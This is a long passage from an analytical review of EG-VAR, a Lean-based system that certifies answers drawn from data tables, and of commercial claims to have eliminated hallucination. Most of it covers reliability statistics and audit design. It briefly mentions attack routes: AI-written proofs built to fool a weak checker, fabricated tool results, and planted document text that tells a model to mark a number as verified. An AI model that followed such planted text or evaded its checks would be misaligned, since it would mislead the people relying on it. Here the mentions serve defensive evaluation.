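A compliant proof also can't contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It must use either `mkVerified` or both a recorded tool result and an interpretation rule.

If both conditions hold, every tool-result axiom the proof depends on corresponds to an earlier tool run in the log, and every other axiom belongs to EG-VAR's library, Lean's standard axioms or the approved rules for the source.

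By Theorem 3.2 ("No deductive errors"), every inference step the system accepts in a VERIFIED output type-checks in the Lean 4 kernel under the declared axioms. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so type-checking a proof confirms that it proves the statement.

Much of Theorem 3.1 follows from its second condition, since a compliant file contains only permitted axioms by definition. The theorem mainly adds that the recorded results come from real tool runs. Ren proves this by inspecting each place where the Python program writes axioms into the Lean file and showing that the program can't write a result before a query has returned one. The proof covers one version of the program, and Lean hasn't checked it. The Python file has more than 4,400 lines, compared with about 1,000 in the Lean library that an auditor would have to read.

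The guarantee of "no deductive errors" holds only relative to the axioms. If an interpretation rule is wrong, Lean can derive a false conclusion from it through valid steps. Two conflicting table cells shouldn't allow a proof of 2 = 5, even though anything follows from contradictory axioms in ordinary logic, because EG-VAR keeps claims about the world separate from Lean's ordinary mathematical statements. Ren treats this protection as an implementation detail and doesn't state it as a theorem.

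### What the theorems take on trust

The table gives hypothetical errors that could lead EG-VAR to certify a false answer.

| Trusted part | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Query tools | A tool for adding up columns skips the last row |
| Runtime | The program records a result that no query returned |
| Interpretation rules | A rule treats growth at current prices as growth at constant prices |
| Source data | The table misprints 5.7% as 7.5% |
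| Lean kernel and EG-VAR's library | A bug lets an invalid proof through |

The interpretation rules deserve the most scrutiny, because each new table needs its own. Ren calls them "audited", but AI models did most of the auditing for the test tables. Claude Sonnet drafted the rules, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren, the only human involved, reviewed acceptance rates and recurring faults across whole batches but did not edit individual rules. A statistics office could probably do better for its own tables, because its staff know what each column means.

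Anyone with the Lean file, the tool log, and the exact versions of the library and the rules can recheck a certified answer without running the language model. But rerunning Lean doesn't repeat the original queries, so a dishonest operator could invent a tool result and write a valid proof from it. An auditor with the original table could catch this by rerunning the queries. Ren suggests that EG-VAR could also run inside secure hardware, which can provide evidence of which program ran. PCN addresses a related problem with an optional extension in which data providers digitally sign their records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

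Lean's manual recommends a stricter check than the one EG-VAR uses. It groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with potentially malicious ones, because the code that builds a proof can perform arbitrary actions when it runs. It recommends checking these proofs with `comparator`, which builds the proof in a protected environment and can check it with several independently written kernels. EG-VAR runs Lean on the file and inspects the list of axioms, which catches incomplete proofs and unexpected axioms but not every deliberate attack. This may be adequate for a model that makes mistakes but doesn't try to defeat the check, but a system presented as working with any model should use the stricter check.

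The proof in the Inquisition example has another problem, because it does the final arithmetic with `native_decide`. According to Lean's manual, this command makes a proof depend on the entire Lean compiler instead of just the much smaller kernel, and Lean records the dependence as an extra axiom. That axiom isn't in any of Ren's permitted groups, so the proof as printed seems to fall outside Theorem 3.1. Ren reports that all the proofs in the main test passed the axiom check, so the code may differ from the description. Calculating sums this small inside the kernel should avoid the problem.

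### Other checkers

Researchers had combined language models with formal checkers before EG-VAR. Ren compares several of these systems by what they check and what can still go wrong.

TabVer (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) checks statements against tables using arithmetic and natural logic, which reasons directly with the words of a sentence instead of first translating it into formulas. The older ProoFVer uses natural logic to check statements against written evidence. In both systems, trained models help build the proof or match the statement to the evidence. If a model matches "growth in 2024" to the column for 2023, the verdict can be wrong even when the logic that follows is correct.

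FoVer, published in 2025, translates a model's written reasoning into logical formulas and gives them to Z3, a program that tests whether formulas are consistent. This can expose a contradiction but can miss an invented figure, because reasoning that starts from one can still be consistent. Amazon sells automated reasoning checks that compare a model's output with a policy, such as a company's rules on refunds. Ren lists the checker as proprietary and its remaining risks as undisclosed, so customers have to trust Amazon for more of the process.

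| System | What it checks | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| PCN | A number against its record | The record, and the sentence around the number |
| TabVer, ProoFVer | A statement against a table or text | Trained models that link the statement to the evidence |
| FoVer | Whether written reasoning is consistent | The facts the reasoning starts from |
| Amazon's checks | Output against a written policy | A proprietary checker |
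| EG-VAR | A formal claim against recorded tool results | Tools, runtime, interpretation rules, source data and Lean |

Systems that prove mathematical theorems in Lean, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, also pair an untrusted model with a trusted kernel. They don't need tool records or interpretation rules, because a theorem doesn't depend on what a table contains. Other systems use secure hardware or cryptography to prove that a particular program ran on particular data. Ren points out that such a program can still produce a wrong answer, and that these proofs could be combined with EG-VAR's.

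### What a support guarantee contains

Let *E* be the recorded evidence, *R* the accepted rules and *p* a precisely stated claim. A support guarantee is a proof that

if the system labels *p* "verified", then *p* follows from *E* and *R*.

For PCN, *p* is the statement that a number matches a particular record. The rest of the sentence isn't part of *p*, so a verified 5.5% can appear beside the wrong year. For EG-VAR, *p* is the whole Lean goal with the answer filled in, such as Cleopatra having the largest diameter in the table. The answer comes from the proof, so it can't differ from what Lean checked. But the guarantee doesn't cover any paragraph that a language model then writes around that answer.

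The guarantee also doesn't require the system to answer, so a program that never labels anything "verified" satisfies it.

A certified answer can still be wrong if *p* isn't what the user asked. According to Lean's manual, the same limit applies in mathematics, where Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement. An economist might spot a mistranslated question if the system displayed *p* in plain words, but few users could spot it in Lean code.

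The rules in *R* can also be wrong, and one bad rule for a popular table could produce thousands of certified errors. Correcting the rule would prevent the same error in future answers, and the saved proofs would show which past answers to withdraw.

Finally, the evidence in *E* may not match the world. A system that read the Philippine figures in February 2025 could have certified growth of 5.6% for 2024. That proof would still pass after the April revision, because it depends on the saved query result, not the current table. If *p* included the release date, the certified claim would remain true after a revision.

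## How often certified answers are right

EG-VAR's theorems guarantee that a certified answer follows from recorded evidence and accepted rules, but only testing can show how often such answers are right. Ren ran three tests on questions about single tables. In the first two, the system received each question already written as a Lean statement, called a goal. In the third, a language model had to write the goal.

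### When the system receives the reading

The first test used 120 questions from TableBench, a public collection of questions about tables. AI models selected questions they judged unambiguous and wrote a Lean goal for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then answered all 120 in four setups.

| Set-up | Answers matching the reference |
|---|---|
| Table only | 107 |
| Table and query tools | 113 |
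| The same, limited to a list of approved queries | 114 |
| EG-VAR, with the same tools and list | 120 |

The last two set-ups had the same tools, but EG-VAR also had the Lean goal, which fixed what each question meant, so the difference of six questions does not measure the value of proofs alone.

One of the six questions was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?", about a table of earthquakes. The reference answer was a date, 27 November 1954. Sonnet with the same tools answered 08:36, the time of day, which is at least as natural a reading of "which time". EG-VAR could not give a time of day because its Lean goal required a date. Ren acknowledges that proof checking alone does not explain this success.

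Another question was how many more goals a league's top forward had scored than its top midfielder. The reference answer was 7, but Sonnet with tools answered 6. In the third test, where Sonnet wrote its own proof goal for the same question, EG-VAR certified the answer 6. Sonnet had used the column for league goals instead of total goals, and the proof requirement did not prevent this error.

A third question asked for the total population of regions where more than a certain percentage of people are Manchu, an ethnic group who live mainly in China. EG-VAR's answer matched the reference answer of 3,123,625,869, which is more than twice the population of China. Presumably the table has rows for national totals as well as provinces, and the sum includes both. Sonnet's answer of 153,259,452 was counted as wrong and may well have been, but it was at least possible. The score of 120 therefore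 measures agreement with the prepared readings, which could be mistaken.

In the other three cases, Sonnet counted or averaged the wrong rows. For example, it counted four parties with over 10% of the vote when there were three. Proof checking probably helped more here, because the goal specified which rows to include and the kernel would have rejected a proof about different ones. A fairer test would have given Sonnet the same reading in plain English, but none of the four set-ups did.

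### Tables that contradict what a model has learned

For the second test, Ren changed one or two cells in each table to contradict well-known facts. Some changes were extreme, such as an Italian GDP of $50. Others were between 10 and 25%, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa at 4,634. The table below shows how many of the 20 questions in each group the models answered according to the altered data. Haiku 4.5 is a smaller Anthropic model.

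| Set-up | Sonnet, extreme changes | Sonnet, small changes | Haiku, extreme changes | Haiku, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| With query tools | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Whenever an answer departed from the altered data, the model had overridden the data with its prior knowledge. In one table, Ren changed Egypt's population from about 85 million to 12 and left Yemen's at 25,252,000. Sonnet retrieved both numbers but answered that Egypt had the larger population. It did this in all three attempts, and in three more when the question began "According to the table below". EG-VAR answered "Yemen" because its proof had to use the name the query returned.

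The best answer would state that 12 is an implausible population for Egypt, but EG-VAR's proof does not test whether a figure is plausible.

Like Lean, ordinary code can prevent prior override. A program that compares the two populations and displays the name beside the larger one would also give "Yemen" every time. Haiku never overrode the table when it had tools, although it is the weaker model. Wording can help too. In a pilot with 12 questions, each asked three times, adding "According to the table below" raised Sonnet's score with tools from 30 to 33 out of 36.

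Ren wrote down success criteria before running the tests, and one was not met. It required a model with tools to override the table in at least 30% of comparisons, and in at least three of the five subjects. With extreme changes, Sonnet overrode the table only for country populations. Ren reported the failure and designed the group of smaller changes in response. With these, Sonnet overrode the table in four subjects, and Ren presents this as meeting the criterion, but Sonnet had no tools in those tests. With tools, it overrode the table in only 6 of 30 attempts, all on two pairs (Egypt and Yemen, and Madrid and Berlin), so the criterion as written was still not met.

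The scores also leave out ten questions per group that asked for a single cell or a sum. Ren excluded them because they don't trigger prior override, so a more ordinary mix of questions would show a smaller advantage for EG-VAR.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, found a similar pattern in other models. They wrote 214 questions about a football database and asked each one twice, once with the real data and once with altered data. The models had no query tools. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy on the altered data when it only had to look up a value in one table. It lost 10 percentage points when it had to connect several tables, and 19 when it also had to select, order or compare rows. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best model they tested, lost 5 points on the hardest questions. Many of the models' explanations referred to real-world facts, but Wang and Liu did not systematically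 check whether the wrong answers matched the real data, so prior override may not account for the whole loss.

### When a model writes the formal question

The third test is closest to real use. Sonnet received the same 120 questions and wrote the Lean goals itself, but it still had the prepared interpretation rules for each table.

| Outcome | Questions | Certified as verified |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference answer | 101 | Yes |
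| Followed another defensible reading, which Sonnet had logged | 5 | Yes |
| Differed because of a fault in the benchmark | 2 | Yes |
| Misread the question | 4 | Yes |
| Abstained after the kernel rejected the proof | 3 | No |
| Found no proof, or wrote no goal | 5 | No |

Ren reports a misreading rate of 3.3% (4 out of 120). A reader of a certified answer needs the share of certified answers that are wrong, which is 3.6% (4 out of about 112). If the five alternative readings also count as errors, because the user may have meant the other reading, the share rises to 8% (9 out of about 112).

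There is no sign that certification made Sonnet's answers more accurate on ordinary tables. In the first test, Sonnet with the same tools but without proofs matched the reference on 114 of 120 questions, or 95%. In the third test, the certified answers matched it on 101 of 112, or 90%. Seven of the eleven mismatches are excusable under Ren's categories, but Sonnet's answer of 08:36 in the first test was given no such allowance. With equal allowances, the two error rates would probably be similar, and the numbers are too small to rank them.

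EG-VAR did help on altered tables. When Sonnet wrote its own goals for the 20 questions with extreme changes, EG-VAR certified the table's answer on all 20, while Sonnet with tools alone gave it on 16.

The two benchmark faults also cast some doubt on the perfect score in the first test. If the reference answers were the same in both tests, EG-VAR must have matched two faulty answers to score 120.

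One of the four misreadings came from a question that asked for the average market value of the "top 5 companies" in oil and gas. It went wrong at the first step:

1. Sonnet wrote a Lean goal for the average market value of companies in the oil and gas industry, without "top 5".
2. The query tool correctly averaged all the oil and gas companies in the table and returned 241.6 billion.
3. An interpretation rule turned this result into a claim about the companies.
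4. The kernel accepted the proof, and the system certified 241.6 billion.

The average for the five largest companies was 276.06 billion, so the certified answer was about 12% too low. The rules for this table allowed an average over the top few rows, so Sonnet could have written the right goal.

Another question asked for the average prominence (how far a peak rises above the land around it) of mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that are at least 3,000 metres high. Sonnet's goal left out the country and added a condition that every mountain in the table met, so EG-VAR certified an average of about 2,346 metres instead of 2,606.

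Ren also gives a misreading rate of 1.7% for Claude Opus, a stronger model, but an appendix shows that Opus attempted only nine of the 120 questions. These were the four that Sonnet had misread and the five for which it had found no proof or written no goal. Opus misread two of the nine. The 1.7% is 2 divided by 120, which assumes that Opus would have misread none of the other 111 questions, all of which Sonnet had read correctly. That assumption may be close to the truth, but the test can't confirm it because Opus never attempted those questions.

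### Formalization errors in other fields

Mathematicians and software engineers have the same problem when they use models to turn ordinary language into formal statements. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 198 of its translations as well formed, but human reviewers judged at least 54 of those, more than a quarter, to have the wrong meaning. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of well-formed translations, but nearly half of the increase came from translations judged to have the wrong meaning.

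Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues found one mistranslation by GPT-6 Astra and three by Claude Opus 5.5, or about 0.5% and 1.4% of each model's well-formed translations. The true rates could be higher, because the review covered only translations that an AI judge had rejected. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Even so, current models would probably misread fewer of Ren's questions than Sonnet 4.6 did.

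Ren suggests reducing misreadings further by having three models formalize each question independently and checking whether they agree. The code for this exists, but Ren has not evaluated it. Results from Amazon Web Services suggest that agreement is not always reliable. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) had models translate security requirements such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One translation might require a particular kind of certificate, while a weaker one accepts any valid password or token. Choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 5 of the 20 cases that experts judged.

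Acar and Goldweber instead arranged the translations from strictest to weakest and asked a model about the difference between each neighbouring pair. This method made no unsafe choice in the 20 cases, but it made at least three in another 152. A system that abstained unless all three models agreed would be stricter than a majority vote, but it would still certify any misreading that all three shared.

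Mistakes by the user make formalization harder. *LeanSide* (2026) describes software that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake that Lean would not accept, and the software corrected it while trying to get the step accepted. Similarly, if someone asked a data system how far Philippine growth fell in 2024, when it rose, the system might certify the size of the change without mentioning the false premise.

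### How far the results extend

Ren's questions were easier than many that people ask. Models selected them for being unambiguous, yet at least five of the 120 still had a second defensible reading. About 88% needed only one query. EG-VAR answered all 120 in the first test, so every question must have had a suitable interpretation rule, and the selection may have favoured questions that suited the system.

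Each question also came with the right table. In practice, a system has to find the table and choose between versions, such as the January and April estimates of Philippine growth. The tests don't cover either step, or conflicts between sources.

The comparison models had to answer every question, while EG-VAR could abstain. If Sonnet had been allowed to abstain, it might have avoided some of its six errors in the first test, but it might also have declined some questions it answered correctly.

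Ren is the only author, so one person designed the system, the tests and the categories for its mistakes, and no one else reviewed the model-written goals and rules. Outside reviewers might disagree about which readings are defensible or find more faults in the reference answers. Such faults are common in this field, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found many of them in two popular tests of turning questions into database queries.

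No other group seems to have replicated the results. A companion workshop abstract, *EG-VAR*, repeats the figures and acknowledges that an answer may be "formally checked against the wrong empirical claim".

### Whether anyone would notice a certified error

Ren argues that the remaining misreadings are "an auditable accuracy target". Each certified answer comes with a file containing the Lean goal, so an auditor who can read Lean could see that "top 5" is missing. This is an advantage over an ordinary chatbot answer, which may give no sign of how the model interpreted the question.

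However, a reader who sees only "241.6 billion, verified" has no reason to suspect the figure, because the label would look the same beside 276.06 billion. Ren describes the remaining failures as auditable rather than silent in the main text but calls the misreadings "silent" in an appendix, which better describes what such a reader would experience.

Ren could find the four misreadings because the questions had reference answers. An auditor without reference answers would have to compare each goal with its question. A random sample of ten of the 112 certified answers would have about a 32% chance of including at least one of the four.

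The system's log of how it interpreted each question would sometimes help an auditor. For the question about oil companies, the log recorded that the system had chosen a plain average. For the question about mountains, it listed a filter for the Democratic Republic of the Congo that was missing from the Lean goal, so an auditor who relied on the log would have missed the error. Ren proposes having a program compare the log with the goal.

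Most readers probably wouldn't look at either. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using AI chat systems rarely checked the sources. With ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. A label may make readers even less likely to check. *Verified, not generated* (2026) found that university students treated a "verified" label on study materials as a substitute for checking them systematically. Those students knew and trusted the person who had done the checking, so readers might rely less on a label from a program.

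People who do check can still miss errors. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people an article, its dataset and several checking tools. The participants judged misleading claims correctly 15 times out of 29, and when they were wrong, they had usually marked the claim as verified.

How well people catch wrong answers also depends on the form of the evidence they see. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge AI-generated answers, about 30% of which were wrong. People who saw relevant passages from the source did about as well as those who had the full document, and worked faster. People who saw a language model's explanation of the answer caught fewer errors. A fluent explanation of an EG-VAR proof might therefore make a misreading harder to notice.

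A plain statement of the question the system answered would probably help more. In *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026), one model translates a formal statement back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. For the oil companies, the translation might read "the average market value of all oil and gas companies in the table", and the missing "top 5" would be easy to spot. Such descriptions can also help people. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, gave reviewers readable summaries of formal rules about who can access a computer system. On the hardest task, the reviewers' accuracy rose from 39% to 93%.

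The translation back into English can also go wrong, but this seems to happen less often. In *LeanSide*, it contributed to 4 of the 40 misrepresented steps. EG-VAR may not need a model for this translation, because nine kinds of claim, such as counts, sums and averages, covered all 120 questions in the first test. A program could use a fixed template for each kind to write an English sentence that includes every condition in the Lean goal.

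## What a credible claim of elimination must show

Companies have advertised AI products as free of hallucination since at least 2023, and Ren presents EG-VAR as a path toward eliminating hallucination in claims drawn from data. An afternoon of testing without errors is weak evidence that such a product never hallucinates, because a product with a 1% error rate has about a 60% chance of answering 50 independent questions without a mistake.

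A credible claim of elimination has to meet eight requirements, which concern what the claim covers, why the failure can't happen, and who has checked. Each requirement costs money to meet or limits what a seller can advertise, so each is open to the objection that it is too strict.

### What the claim covers

A seller who claims to have eliminated hallucination has to define it in writing before running any tests. Suppose a test of 200 answers about growth rates finds six errors. Three repeat a misprint in the source, two use the fiscal year instead of the calendar year, and one matches nothing in the source. A seller who picks the definition afterwards can report an error rate of 3%, or 1.5% by blaming the misprints on the source, or 0.5% by also calling the two mix-ups ambiguous. To rule this out, researchers can preregister a study, which means publishing its plan and questions before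 running it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues did this before testing AI tools for legal research in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

A seller who claims to have eliminated hallucination doesn't have to settle researchers' disagreement about what hallucination is. Any of the usual definitions will do, as long as the seller uses the same one in the advertisement and the test. If an unexpected kind of error turns up, the seller can add a category for it and still report the result under the original definition.

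The claim must also state which questions and sources it covers, clearly enough for users to tell whether their own question is included. "Growth rates in the April 2025 release of the Philippine national accounts" is clear enough, but "questions like those in our benchmark" isn't, because users don't know what those questions look like. Mondaq's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny Of AI Advertising Claims* describes a similar problem with an "AI-Powered" baby monitor, which worked only at certain distances and with the baby in view. The National Advertising Division (NAD), a US self-regulatory body, recommended that the seller disclose these limits clearly.

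A narrow scope is harder to sell, and customers will ask questions outside it. The software can abstain from answering those questions, but if it can't recognize them, the seller has no basis for promising anything about the answers.

A claim of elimination must report coverage, the share of questions the program answers, alongside the error rate, because a program that always abstains makes no errors. A single coverage figure can be unfair to a careful product because it depends on what people ask, but the seller can report coverage separately for lookups, calculations and comparisons. The claim can still be true when coverage is low, but somebody will then have to answer more of the questions by other means.

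### What zero errors in a test can show

Suppose a tester asks *n* questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the probability of finding at least one error in the test would have been more than 95%.

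| Error-free trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

EG-VAR's perfect score on 120 questions with prepared goals is therefore compatible with an error rate as high as one in 40. Its perfect score on each group of 20 questions about altered tables is compatible with a rate of nearly one in seven. These bounds are based only on the test results and don't account for EG-VAR's proofs, which are separate evidence.

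Even at an error rate of 0.1%, a report with 100 independent claims has a 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> = 9.5% chance of containing an error. Getting that chance below 1% requires an error rate of about one in 10,000, and supporting a claim of that rate takes about 30,000 error-free trials. At five minutes per answer, checking them would take 2,500 hours. If the checkers found one error, the upper bound on the error rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and they would need about 47,000 trials.

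The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the questions users will ask. Suppose 1,000 test questions come from 20 tables, and a bad interpretation rule makes every answer about its table wrong. The test then provides little more information about bad rules than 20 trials would, and the bound for that kind of failure is closer to 13.9% than to 0.3%. Representative questions are at least as hard to obtain as independent trials. Ren's questions, for example, were ones that AI models had judged unambiguous, so the bound of 2.5% doesn't apply to the questions people type into a search box.

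The tester also has to notice every error. If graders catch only 80% of them, the bound for 120 trials rises from 2.5% to 3.1%. The questions have to be new as well, because a developer who fixes each error and reruns the same test will eventually score 100%, and that score is almost no evidence of accuracy on other questions.

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software, where a common target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the formula above, supporting that rate would take three billion failure-free hours, or over 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing can't establish such rates in any practical amount of time. They also considered running several separately written programs and comparing their outputs. The programs'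 failure rates multiply together only if the programs fail independently, and experiments can't confirm independence at such low rates either. The same difficulty applies when a second language model checks the first.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a failure-free run is the only evidence, the chance that another run of the same length will also be failure-free is about one half. For example, if all error rates seemed equally likely at the start, then after 120 correct answers the probability that the next 120 will all be correct is 121/241, or about 50%.

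Regulators approve flight-control software on the basis of evidence about how engineers designed, reviewed and analysed it, as well as tests. A claim that hallucination is impossible needs the same kind of evidence, because no finite number of tests can bring the upper bound on the hallucination rate to zero.

### A mechanism, with its trusted parts listed

The seller has to explain why the defined failure can't happen. For PCN, the explanation is that the program marks a number as verified only after finding a record that matches it. There is no such explanation for a conformal method, because it only bounds the error rate.

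The explanation must also list what is assumed without proof. Otherwise, a seller could prove one component sound and let buyers believe the proof covers the whole product. Ren sets a good example by listing both EG-VAR's trusted parts and the problems its guarantee does not cover.

Elimination here means impossibility under stated assumptions, so a system can qualify even though every proof depends on a compiler, a processor and the people who wrote the rules. Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. An outsider can read a thousand lines of code or audit a table of column definitions, but nobody can inspect a large language model in the same way. If the stated assumptions include "the model understands the question", the seller has eliminated a failure inside the system but has only reduced the number of wrong answers that users receive.

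### Tests from the question to the screen

A system with a protective mechanism still has to be tested from an ordinary question through to what the user sees, because errors can enter before or after the part the mechanism protects. EG-VAR's four certified misreadings appeared only when a model wrote the goals, and a model can also introduce errors when it describes a certified figure.

These tests measure the parts that the mechanism doesn't cover and can show that one of its assumptions is false, even though they can't establish a rate of zero. A single certified figure that differs from its record would refute PCN's guarantee or expose a fault in the program.

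A random sample of users' questions will include few of the hardest cases, so the seller has to test these separately and decide beforehand what a good response would be:

- An ambiguous question, such as one about growth in "the last year", should get an answer that states the period, or a request to clarify.
- An outdated source should at least show its date. An answer of 5.6% for Philippine growth in 2024 is fine if it carries the label "first estimate, January 2025".
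- When two sources conflict, the system should show both values or follow a published rule about which has priority.
- For adversarial cases, testers should try to get a false claim certified, for example by planting text in a document that tells the model to mark a number as verified.

Results for these groups belong in separate rows, since an average would hide a weakness in any one of them. Separate rows also keep trick questions from making a product look worse than it is in everyday use. Nobody can list every possible attack, which is another reason to want a mechanism like PCN's. It also covers attacks that no tester has thought of, provided the attacker can't reach the record or the checking program.

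### Outside checks and clear labels

People with no stake in the result must be able to repeat the tests. Developers who grade their own product can give it the benefit of the doubt without meaning to, and even careful graders disagree. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person relabel 48 answers using only their written criteria, and that person reached the same overall verdict on 85.4% of them. The other seven were judgment calls, and a team that reports zero errors may have decided all such cases in its product's favor.

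Testers who can use a product don't need its code to replicate a result, so a company can't rule out replication by objecting that its code is secret. Access to the product can be hard to get, however. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues and let them test its main AI tool only after they had published their first results. Companies can also object that they update their models every few weeks, so any replication would soon be out of date. Frequent updates matter less if the claim rests on a mechanism, because an auditor can check the trusted parts and the company can leave them unchanged when it replaces the model.

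Finally, the display has to show which parts of an answer the system has not certified. In "Growth was 5.7% ✓ because of higher public spending", the tick certifies only the figure but seems to cover the explanation too. A general warning doesn't solve this. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's competition authority that no known method completely removes hallucinations. To close the authority's case in December 2025, DeepSeek agreed to a permanent banner telling users to check every answer. The warning is accurate, but it is the same whether a figure is correct or invented.

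Marks on every sentence would clutter the page, and the evidence on references suggests that many readers would ignore them. A simpler layout would put certified claims in a box and everything else below it under a heading such as "Not checked". Leaving unchecked claims unmarked isn't enough, because readers rarely notice that a mark is missing. In the legal tests, Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was suppressing citations to bad law, which would make the claims most likely to be false also the hardest to check.

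### Acurai and the 37 answers

The company Acurai (2024) made one of the boldest claims when it announced "the complete elimination of hallucinations in large language models" in a December press release. The evidence came from *100% Hallucination Elimination Using Acurai*, by Wood and Forbes (2024), who work for the company. They later narrowed the title to *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*.

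RAGTruth is a public collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied passages, in which annotators marked the errors. Acurai's method is based on the theory that models hallucinate when they confuse two things with similar names. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was given a passage about calcium and asked for facts about magnesium, and it attributed calcium's melting point to magnesium. Acurai's software therefore splits a question about both metals into separate questions, rewrites the passages as simple statements, and pairs each question with only the statements that concern it. It also replaces confusing names and reference numbers with placeholders and restores the originals afterwards.

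This could plausibly help with statistics, where a model may confuse growth in 2023 with growth in 2024. But the theory that every hallucination comes from such confusion is a strong claim. A language model still writes each answer, and nothing checks the answer before the user sees it, so the method cannot rule out an unfaithful assertion.

The test consisted of 37 cases in which RAGTruth's annotators judged that GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo had contradicted the passages. Wood and Forbes ran the same models on these cases with Acurai and found no departures from the passages. By the formula above, 37 error-free trials give an upper bound of 7.8% on the error rate. Wood and Forbes calculated a similar range and wrote that they expect Acurai to eliminate between 91% and 100% of hallucinations under the same conditions, so their own estimate allows for some hallucinations to remain.

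Every case in the test was a past failure, so the models would probably have answered some correctly on a second attempt without Acurai. Wood and Forbes describe no such rerun for comparison. The test also excluded questions that the models had originally answered correctly, so it can't show whether rewriting the passages introduces new errors.

Wood and Forbes graded the answers themselves but published them so that others could check. They clearly defined hallucination as any deviation from the supplied passages, and openly stated the study's limits. The passages had to be correct, there were only three per question, nearly all were relevant, and the models came from a single family. The opening claim of the press release omitted these limits. Gandolfi's generally favourable open review (2025) credits Acurai with 100% "factual correctness", but Wood and Forbes had tested only whether answers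 agreed with the passages.

### Legal research tools

The legal publisher LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its tool Lexis+ AI. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its tool CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Both companies relied on retrieval from their own collections of legal documents. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools on just over 200 questions. These included some from the bar exam, some about recent changes in the law, and some with false premises.

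An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined the question, responded with something irrelevant, or cited nothing for its main points. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of the rest |
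|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

The table shows why a claim of elimination must report coverage as well as the error rate. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and those it gave were about twice as likely to be wrong as Lexis+ AI's.

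Whether LexisNexis's promise was false depends on how hallucination is defined. A program that builds links only from its own database can guarantee that every link leads to a real document, which would be a small but real case of elimination. But when asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be "hallucination-free" in this sense. They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025 in 2024, which would break even the narrow promise.

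The study probably overstates how often a lawyer would meet an error in routine work, because many of the questions probed known weaknesses and a single false statement failed an answer. That rule especially hurts Westlaw's tool, whose answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The rates are also too old to describe current products. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the tests and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This is a better claim because LexisNexis admits that the rest of an answer may be wrong. A lawyer still has to read the linked case to check whether it supports the answer.

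### Pieces Technologies

The requirements for a claim of elimination also apply to a claim of a very low error rate. Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). The attorney general found that such figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

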